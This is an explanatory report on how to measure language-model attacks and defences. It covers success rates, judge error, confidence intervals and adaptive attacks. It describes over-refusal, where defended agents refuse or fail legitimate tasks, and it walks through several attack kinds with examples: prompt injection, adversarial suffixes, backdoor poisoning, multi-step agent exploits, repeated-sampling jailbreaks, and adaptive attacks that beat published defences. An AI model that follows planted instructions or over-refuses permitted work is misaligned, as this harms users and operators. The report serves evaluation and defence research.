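# Measuring attacks and defences in language models: attack success, refusal precision, utility and false positives

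## Attacks, defences and what can be counted

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and responds to the text a user gives it. Developers can build these models into *agents*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, uses the output to choose and call a function (a *tool*), and feeds the result into the next prompt. An agent with the right tools can read email, run code or pay a bill. Attackers have found ways to make models and agents act against the people who rely on them, and developers have built defences in response. To test a defence, evaluators give the system both attacks and ordinary tasks and count the outcomes.

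This report relies mainly on four measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. *Refusal precision* is the share of refused requests that the system was right to refuse. *Utility preservation* is how much legitimate work the system still completes with the defence in place. A *false-positive budget* is the highest rate of false alarms that the operator of a deployment will accept, fixed before detection is measured. A system can easily do well on one measure by doing badly on another. For example, a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate work.

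### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads in one stream. NIST traces the weakness to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who controls only the messages they send. For example, a developer restricts a cooking assistant to recipes, and a user tells it to drop the restriction and write a limerick about trains. Any harm falls on the developer or on whomever the restriction protected. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model but plants an instruction in text it will later read, such as a line in a hotel review telling any AI reader to end its summary with a fact about penguins. The harm often falls on an innocent user who asks an agent to summarise the reviews, because the planted line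 could instead ask for a tool call. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants the agent to use a tool the user never asked for, or to use the right tool with the wrong details, such as a different account number on a payment. An evaluator can therefore check in each run whether the agent followed the planted instruction and whether it finished the user's task.

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request the model would otherwise refuse. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against such strings, writes the attack as P = Q ◇ S, where the prompt P is the question Q followed by S, a sequence of k tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). A search program finds S by repeatedly changing the string and keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. Many searches aim for a reply that opens with a word like "Sure".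 In a harmless example, a chatbot told to keep a film's ending secret might reveal it when a string of apparent gibberish is added to the question. The attacker is again the user and controls the prompt. Some searches also need the model's weights (its internal numbers), but an attacker can run the search on a model with public weights and try the resulting suffix on a closed one. Since the attacker wants the answer, the people at risk are third parties against whom someone could use it. The evaluator counts replies, and a person or a program has to judge whether each one really complies.

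Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training data and need not touch the finished model. Some poisoning only makes the model worse. A *backdoor*, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, produces a chosen misbehaviour when a trigger appears in the input and leaves accuracy on other inputs intact. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In a separate experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The victims may be the developer and anyone who later uses the model or builds products on it. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because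 they do not contain the trigger, so an evaluator who knows the trigger has to count how often the misbehaviour occurs with and without it.

Multi-step exploitation of an agent spreads the harm over several actions, each of which looks innocent. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker asks an agent to compress a document into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to clear out all old archives, which leaves no copy. The attacker can send the agent messages, perhaps through a stolen account or a shared agent, but cannot alter its tools, and the owner of the files bears the loss. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also considers an attacker who works through the agent's surroundings. In its example, a shopper tells an agent to buy cheaply, and a series of product descriptions nudges it towards a particular brand. *SoK*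 (2026), a survey of the ways into tool-using agents, adds the "cross-tool pivot", in which the use of one tool sets up an attack through another. For example, a program writes a file that a file reader later picks up. The natural unit to count is the *run*, one complete attempt at a task with all its steps, because a check on each step alone may find nothing wrong.

These kinds of attack overlap. Indirect injection can start a multi-step exploit, and the kind of search program that finds suffixes can also write injection text. An evaluation that reports one figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include attacks of very different strengths.

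### Where a defence can sit

A defence can screen the text, change the model or limit the agent's actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 papers on prompt injection defences in this way, with 18 on text, 7 on the model and 16 on execution.

A filter reads text on its way into or out of the model. For example, a small classifier might inspect each web page an agent retrieves and withhold any page that seems to contain an instruction. Filters are the easiest defence to score because they record what they flag. Wang and colleagues' text-level category also includes several methods that block nothing, such as putting markers around untrusted passages or paraphrasing each document before the agent sees it. These methods produce no flags to count, so an evaluator has to look at what the agent does.

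A developer can change the model itself by training it further on examples in which the right response is to refuse a harmful request, or to follow the user and disregard instructions inside the data. This kind of defence does not flag attacks, so its effect appears only in the model's answers and actions. To defend against data poisoning, developers can remove suspicious samples before training, reduce their influence during training, or look for a backdoor afterwards and try to repair the model.

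A system rule restricts what a model can do even if it has been fooled. A simple rule may let an agent send email only to addresses in the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. ARGUS monitors the calls a program makes to open files or network connections, compares them with the task the user set, and stops any process that steps outside that task. Rewording the injected instruction is not enough to get round this check, because the process still has to make the same call. But rules can also block legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues tested defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a permission system named Progent did best against attacks that swap one tool for another, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of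 its tasks even with no attack present. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on what it read along the way, which a strict rule forbids.

Authors classify defences differently. Ma and colleagues treat prompt wording as a separate family and count training a model to ignore instructions in data as a "system-level" defence. Two papers that compare system-level defences may therefore be comparing different things.

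### The two-by-two table

A first description of a defence, wherever it sits in the system, only needs to record whether each case was an attack and whether the defence blocked it. "Blocked" can mean that a filter flagged the text, the model refused, or a rule stopped an action. The example below uses an invented set of 1,000 cases, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
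| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- True-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks that the defence blocks: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign cases that it blocks: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Precision, the share of blocked cases that were attacks: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Recall, the share of attacks that the defence blocks: 80 / 100 = 80%.

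Recall and the true-positive rate are the same fraction. People who study detectors tend to use one term, and people who study refusals the other. The false-positive rate and precision both count the same 45 benign cases that were wrongly blocked. These mistakes are only 5% of the 900 benign cases, but more than a third of the 125 blocks. Precision also depends on the mix of attacks and benign cases, which the evaluator chose here and which may not resemble real traffic.

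Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates. The defence above handles 935 of the 1,000 cases correctly, or 93.5%, but a defence that blocks nothing would score 90%. A defence that blocks everything has a perfect true-positive rate, and its failure is visible only in the benign row. Real defences have a milder form of this problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that high attack rejection rates can hide serious failures on benign inputs, because the defences had learned to react to certain words, topics or positions in the prompt.

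### Blocking and outcome

Even a complete table doesn't show what happened after the defence made its decision. Suppose the model ignored the planted instruction in 12 of the 20 attacks that got through and obeyed it in the other 8. The attack success rate is then 8%, although the defence missed 20% of attacks. Suppose also that the agent completes 795 of the 855 legitimate tasks that the defence allowed and fails the other 60. Its *benign utility*, the share of legitimate tasks it completes when no attack is present, is 795 / 900, or about 88%, rather than the 95% that the false-positive rate might suggest. The defence causes only part of this shortfall. If 3 of the 45 blocked tasks would have failed anyway, the agent completes 837 tasks without the defence, so the defence reduces the number of completed tasks by 42.

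In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 43 tasks with an injected instruction and no defence. The model opened the injected text in 41 tasks but never followed it, so the attack success rate was zero. A filter added to this agent could have flagged every injection without preventing a single successful attack. Shaw notes that a cruder attack, or one that adapts to the target, might still work. Attacks can also fail because the injected text never reaches the agent. This happened with 39 of 43 injected texts in an older benchmark that Shaw audited, yet the benchmark counted each as a trial. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not complete any of ten trivial tool-use tasks. Shaw calls its security unmeasurable, since an agent that cannot act cannot carry out an attacker's instructions either.

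Agents also fail benign tasks when no defence is installed. Shaw's "false-rejection rate" counts every benign task in which the agent did not use all the required tools. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, had a false-rejection rate of 7.7% (4 of 52 tasks) with no defence. The rate rose to 11.5% (6 tasks) when a second language model reviewed each tool call. Reported alone, 11.5% would overstate the reviewer's effect, since the difference is only 2 tasks. Two other defences scored 5.8%, slightly better than no defence, which suggests that a difference of one or two tasks is within the noise.

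Models also differ in how they fail tasks. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, sorted the failures of several agents whose documents contained injected text. Without a defence, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 50 of 180 legitimate tasks. It refused in 2, replied in under 50 words in 29, which Pai labels confusion, and tried but got the answer wrong in 19. Llama 3.1 8B failed 45 tasks under the same conditions and refused in 39. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed 48 of Gemini's failures and 6 of Llama's.

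In Pai's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 10 of 180 tasks and refused none when it worked without a filter. Behind Llama Guard 4, a filter that withholds documents it classifies as unsafe, the agent failed 20 of 90, 18 of them by refusal. Pai calls these over-refusals, and for the user they are. But every document in the trials carried an attack, so a two-by-two table would count the same refusals as correct blocks. The loss does appear in *utility under attack*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly while an attack is present. This measure also separates defences that the table treats as equal. ARGUS stops only the offending process and tells the agent what it stopped, so that the agent can look for another way to finish the job. A defence that ended the whole session would also count as "attack, blocked", but the user would get no result.

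Some evaluations now build these distinctions into their scoring. *CounterSteer* (2026), which presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, scores compromise and utility separately. Because extra refusals can pass for security, it also checks cases where the model sometimes takes no action even without an attack, and requires that the defended model not do so more often. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of several defences stacked together, reports benign utility, utility under attack, attack success and the refusal rate on attacked runs as four separate counts. It also audits failed benign runs, distinguishing failures that one defence produces alone from those that arise only when the restrictions of several defences combine, which testing each defence separately would not reveal.

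## What an attack success rate measures

Most people who quote an attack success rate (ASR) do so in order to compare. They test two systems, or one system with and without a defence, and conclude that the one with the lower rate is safer. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Both rates answer the same question, with the same definition of success and an attacker who has the same access and the same number of attempts.
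2. A safe system really would refuse the things the attacker asks for in the test.
3. The *judge* (the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded) is accurate, or at least errs equally on both systems.
4. The gap is too large to be luck.
5. The rate captures what "safer" means to the person who has to choose between the systems.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions drawn from them. It deals mainly with *jailbreaks*, attacks in which a user tries to get an answer that the model would normally refuse, and starts from an analogy with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages matter to doctors only as evidence about future patients. Statisticians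 call the quantity they want to know the *estimand* and the number they compute from the data the *estimate*. For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability α that a given kind of attack succeeds for a goal drawn from all the goals that matter, where success means what the evaluator actually cares about. The ASR is an estimate of α based on the particular prompts, attempts and judge the evaluator used.

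On this account, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR measure its own estimand accurately. Accurate measurement doesn't help if success is badly defined. For example, an evaluator who counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the word "hibiscus" could measure that perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

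### One attempt or several hundred

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate (ASR) in jailbreak papers is, despite its name, a share of goals rather than attacks, and that a goal often counts as reached if any one of several attempts works. The *ASR at k* is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k attempts.

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

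1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392. The increase comes only from the number of attempts, since the model is equally vulnerable on each one.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues presented Generation Exploitation, an attack that keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, they tried 49 settings, drew eight replies from each, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising of the 392 replies. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for adversarial suffixes, but generated only one reply per request for it. Chouldechova and colleagues object that a best-of-392 rate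 and a one-try rate estimate different things, so we can't conclude from the gap which attack is better. GCG goes through 500 versions of its suffix before reaching the final one, and they suggest that scoring the best of 392 of those would have been a fairer comparison.

They also reran the experiment on 100 requests, drawing 49 replies for each request at each setting. On the 13B model, the one-try rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance from almost zero to a low one on some others, and 49 attempts are often enough to succeed on those. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 requests out of 100 and never on the other 80. The ASR is then 20% at either one attempt or 49. If the attack instead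 has a 20% chance on every request each time, the ASR is still 20% at one attempt but almost 100% at 49.

Repeating a request is itself an attack, and a more elaborate attack should beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at the very high temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best method in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and a judge may more often mistake text this random for a success, so the 83% is better treated as a reason for caution about the other figures.

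In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later tested a more ordinary setting, a temperature of 0.8, which is the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. None of the 50 had succeeded on a single try, but after 100 tries the ASR was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but repeating a request gives any model whose answers vary more chances to comply.

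Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could use per goal. On Vicuna 7B, another small open model, an attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies, while an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32% with one reply. When they allowed both attacks up to five replies, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

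The relevant number of attempts, k, depends on the attacker. For someone who can keep querying a model, the ASR at several hundred attempts is the relevant figure. An attacker who plants an instruction in one email to one agent may get only one try. Some developers now publish rates at more than one value of k, which covers both cases. Even at the same k, the effort involved can differ, since one attempt may take a single query and another may take hours of computing.

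Papers also use the same label for different rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rate where the attacker can use a different prompt for each goal, while the paper on an attack called GPTFuzzer uses it for the rate of the single best prompt across all goals. If three prompt templates succeed on four, three and three of ten goals, with no overlap, the ASR is 100% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

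### Why real curves rise more slowly

Putting the ASR measured at one attempt into the formula usually overestimates the ASR at k attempts, because p differs from goal to goal. Suppose p is 1.99% for half the goals in a set and 0.01% for the other half, so that the average is 1%. The formula predicts an ASR of 98% at 392 attempts. The actual ASR would be about 52%, because the attacker would succeed on nearly all of the easier half but only about 4% of the harder half. Reaching 98% would take about 32,000 attempts.

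*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the average success rate grows with repeated attempts. It used data from attacks on several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, with 159 harmful prompts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack, had found that the average roughly follows a power law: −log(ASR at k) ≈ a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. This was puzzling because, for any single goal, −log(ASR at k) should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern for individual goals and traced the slow average to goals with a tiny p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After k attempts, the attacker has reached most goals whose p is well above 1/k, so the remainder depends on how many goals have a p below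 that. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Consistent with this explanation, the attack eventually succeeded on every prompt for Llama 3 8B, so there was no tail of nearly impossible goals, and the average rose faster than a power law.

Researchers disagree about whether the curve is exactly a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of the same attack, reports that the curve isn't a clean power law. Either way, the average ASR at k = 1 does not determine the ASR at k = 100, and the system with the lower ASR at k = 1 can have the higher one at k = 100.

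An evaluator who keeps the results for each goal can make a better estimate. If M recorded attempts at a goal include s successes, the chance that k of them picked at random contain at least one success is 1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 19%. Estimating the chance of success for more than M attempts requires an assumption about how p varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each goal's p as unknown and models it with a beta distribution.

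The attempts also have to differ. If the prompt stays fixed and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, a hundred attempts provide no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another paper on repeated attacks, recommends a quick check, which is to count the distinct replies for each goal, take the median across goals, and divide it by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1.00.

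### When the judge is wrong

Human reading is slow, so most evaluators leave the verdict to a program. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it also counts as successes. (These are the judge's error rates, not those of a defence.) With one attempt per goal, a fraction α of attempts really succeed and the judge counts TPR·α of them. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR·(1 − α) of those. On average, then,

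measured ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and the system's true ASR is 2%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the judge correctly counts 18 of them. It also counts 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The measured ASR is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes are errors. The overestimate is larger for safer systems because they produce more failures that the judge can misclassify.

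Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02. The method comes from disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models that grade answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The evaluator estimates the two error rates by having people label a sample of replies, and Lee and colleagues stress that the final interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. That uncertainty can be most of the total. If people had labelled 200 failures and 200 successes for the judge above, the paper's variance formula would give the corrected 2% a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 1,000 test attempts, so the data would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 6%. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error would still be about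 1.8 points. Labelling more failures would reduce it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR when attacks rarely succeed. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 labelled failures.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a judge reports a false success. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success with probability f, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, f is 1% and each goal gets 50 attempts, so 39.5% of goals would count as reached even if no attack had worked. A judge that seems accurate on single replies may therefore be useless for measuring attack success over 50 attempts.

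Real judges are often much worse than these examples. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, and 84% of the replies it marked as successes were correct. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. The same replies would therefore give very different attack success rates depending on the judge.

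Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The average ASR was 96% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. They read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

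The comparison between systems A and B becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between them. If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, and the TPR were higher than the FPR, the gap would shrink but the order would hold. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on A, but 90% and 30% on B. Readers could not detect the problem from a report that the judge is "80% accurate" on both systems.

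There is good evidence that judges' errors vary in this way. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that changes how a model phrases its answers could therefore lower the ASR without preventing any harmful replies. An evaluator also cannot safely measure the judge on one system and reuse the correction for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that the resulting bias grows as TPR − FPR shrinks. In a test on biology exam questions, where the judges' quality differed sharply between the two models, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system, and the difference between the systems, before trusting any corrected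 comparison.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human check so far, with 6,642 labelled replies from four open models under several attacks. On a balanced sample, four widely used safety judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On one model, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were harmful. That attack draws up to 10,000 replies per request, which gives a judge the most chances to err. But people labelled only replies that a first judge had flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals and makes the judges look worse than they would on a full set. The correction also removes false successes without adding back the real ones that the first judge missed.

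### Luck, and repeats of the same scenario

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate measured on a limited number of goals is partly due to chance. If an attack succeeds on a share r of n independent goals, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Suppose attackers reach 8 of 50 goals on system A (16%) and 14 of 50 on system B (28%). The interval for A runs from 6% to 26%, and the interval for the 12-point gap runs from −4 to 28 points, so we can't conclude from this test which system is more resistant.

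Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the systems goal by goal when both face the same goals, since some goals are harder than others for any system. If the 14 goals reached on B include all 8 reached on A, the systems differ on six goals, all in A's favour, and the interval for the gap narrows to between 3 and 21 points. This calculation requires the result for each goal, not just the two published percentages.

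The usual confidence interval is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 8% to 29% for 8 out of 50.

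The worst case is a test with no successes, because the usual formula then gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the system is certainly invulnerable. The expression for repeated attempts gives a better bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n, which is 6% after 50 trials and 1% after 300. The Llama 3.1 8B agent in Shaw's study, which read the injected text in 41 tasks and never followed it, could have a true rate of up to 7%. Even after 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be 1% per attempt, and an attacker who tries 392 times at that rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

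The bound assumes independent trials, but repeats of one scenario are not independent. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios 30 times each, for 300 runs in total, and sees no successes. An agent that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again, so the repeats add little information about other scenarios. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, mentions a standard correction from survey sampling. It divides the number of runs by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 15%. The evaluator has to assume a value for ρ, because a test with no successes provides no way to estimate it.

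Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Repeats are still useful because they show how p varies between goals and reduce the noise in each goal's result. But for learning about attacks in general, new scenarios are far more useful.

### "Harmful" prompts that are harmless

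A test set can also fail because complying with its prompts would do no harm. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Sent once without any jailbreak, they counted as successful attacks 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, and between 80% and 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were innocuous, such as a request under "Adult Content" for tips on using adult dating apps.

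They then checked all ten prompts on political activities against the text of OpenAI's policy, which at the time prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular groups. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two others clearly would not have, and the remaining seven were borderline. Several prompts only asked whether the model *could* do something. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Llama 3 produced a template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported their highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in this category, despite the policy.

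Harmless prompts in a test set can make the better system look worse. Imagine 160 prompts of which 40 are harmless, and two systems that each comply with 12 of the 120 harmful ones. System A refuses all the harmless prompts and system B answers them. A's ASR is 7.5% and B's is 32.5%, although they are equally safe and B is more useful. Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because nobody has matched the difficulty of their prompts. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder.

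Even with good prompts and an accurate judge, the ASR may not be the right basis for comparing systems, because it gives a rude letter the same weight as a working weapon design. A system with fewer successful attacks may allow more serious harm, and someone choosing between systems may reasonably care more about severity than frequency.

### Finding failures without a rate

*Red teaming* began as a way to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, and many people who do it for a living might say they never set out to measure a rate. If a tester gets an agent to send a customer's records to a stranger, the developer has a fault to fix, whether it took three attempts or three thousand and whether or not the prompts were representative. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They describe such work as a kind of "existence proof" and criticise only the use of its results to make comparisons.

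I think the reply is right about red teaming, but it doesn't help the argument that A is safer than B. A list of failures shows that each of them is possible. A longer list for B may mean that B is weaker, or that the testers spent more time on it. An empty list for A is even weaker evidence, since its value depends on how hard the testers tried.

### What a reported rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release, and that readers can rarely repair this afterwards without detailed logs. Drawing on their recommendations and on the longer checklist of Nguyen and colleagues, a reported ASR should come with:

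- the definition of success, and whether the rate counts attempts, goals or whole runs;
- the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and what the attacker could see and change;
- the source of the goals, and the reason why compliance with them would be harmful;
- the exact version and settings of the system, including the temperature;
- the judge, with its TPR and FPR on human-labelled replies from each system and each attack in the comparison;
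- the raw counts for each goal, and an interval that allows for repeats and related scenarios;
- the result of sending the plain requests the same number of times.

A report can state much of this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "An attacker who could see only the replies made ten attempts at each of 200 goals and reached 9 of them at least once (4.5%, 95% interval 2.4% to 8.3%). Two people read every reply. Plain requests, also sent ten times per goal, reached 4 goals."

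## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Even a carefully reported ASR describes only one attacker. But researchers who introduce a defence often test it against a list of known attacks, measure an ASR near zero, and conclude that the defence is robust, meaning that it would also stop people who set out to beat it. That conclusion follows only if the listed attacks are about as strong as any those people would devise.

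That is rarely true of a *static attack set*, a fixed list of attacks that someone wrote before knowing which defence it would test. Let r(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the defended system. A test with a static set S usually reports the average of r(a) over the attacks in S. A real attacker does not pick from S at random, but looks for the attack with the highest r(a) among all those they can find. If S is public, that includes everything in S. Therefore

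average r(a) in S ≤ highest r(a) in S ≤ highest r(a) the attacker can find

The static rate is a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve, and more runs of S only estimate that bound more precisely. Suppose a filter deletes every sentence that contains the word "ignore", and every attack in S uses that word. The measured ASR is zero however many times S is run, but the filter does nothing against an attacker who uses a synonym.

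Ma and colleagues recall that many defences for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks but failed once somebody adapted the attack. A later study broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

A low static rate may also have nothing to do with the defence, as with the undefended Llama agent in Shaw's study. Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and chat. AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5.

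### Knowledge, feedback and budget

An *adaptive attack* is one the attacker revises based on how the defended system behaves. Its strength depends on what the attacker knows about the defence, what they can see after each attempt, and how many attempts they can make.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON had an ASR of 76%, while one who knew its design and code had an ASR of 95%.

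Feedback can be a single fact, such as whether a payment arrived, or it can include a filter's confidence score and the reasons why each attempt failed. More feedback does not always help the attacker. Ma and colleagues tested this on PIGuard, a classifier they set up to remove any sentence it classified as an injected instruction. With feedback on success alone, their attack program reached an ASR of 28.0%. With the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, it reached 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that the agent ignored. Increasing the budget from two rounds of revision to twelve raised the ASR only from 26.0% to 30.8%.

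### Twelve defences under strong attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences change the wording of the prompt, some train the model further, some filter text, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first uses gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that come close to working. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. The fourth came from a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

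For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and for most defences they reached an ASR above 90%. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions inside data, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the rewriting program raised that to 96%. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring program had not wrongly counted them as successes.

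The table gives their results for the rewriting program on AgentDojo with two of the models they tested. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters. "Utility" is the agent's benign utility on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini: static ASR | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive ASR | Utility (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
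|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
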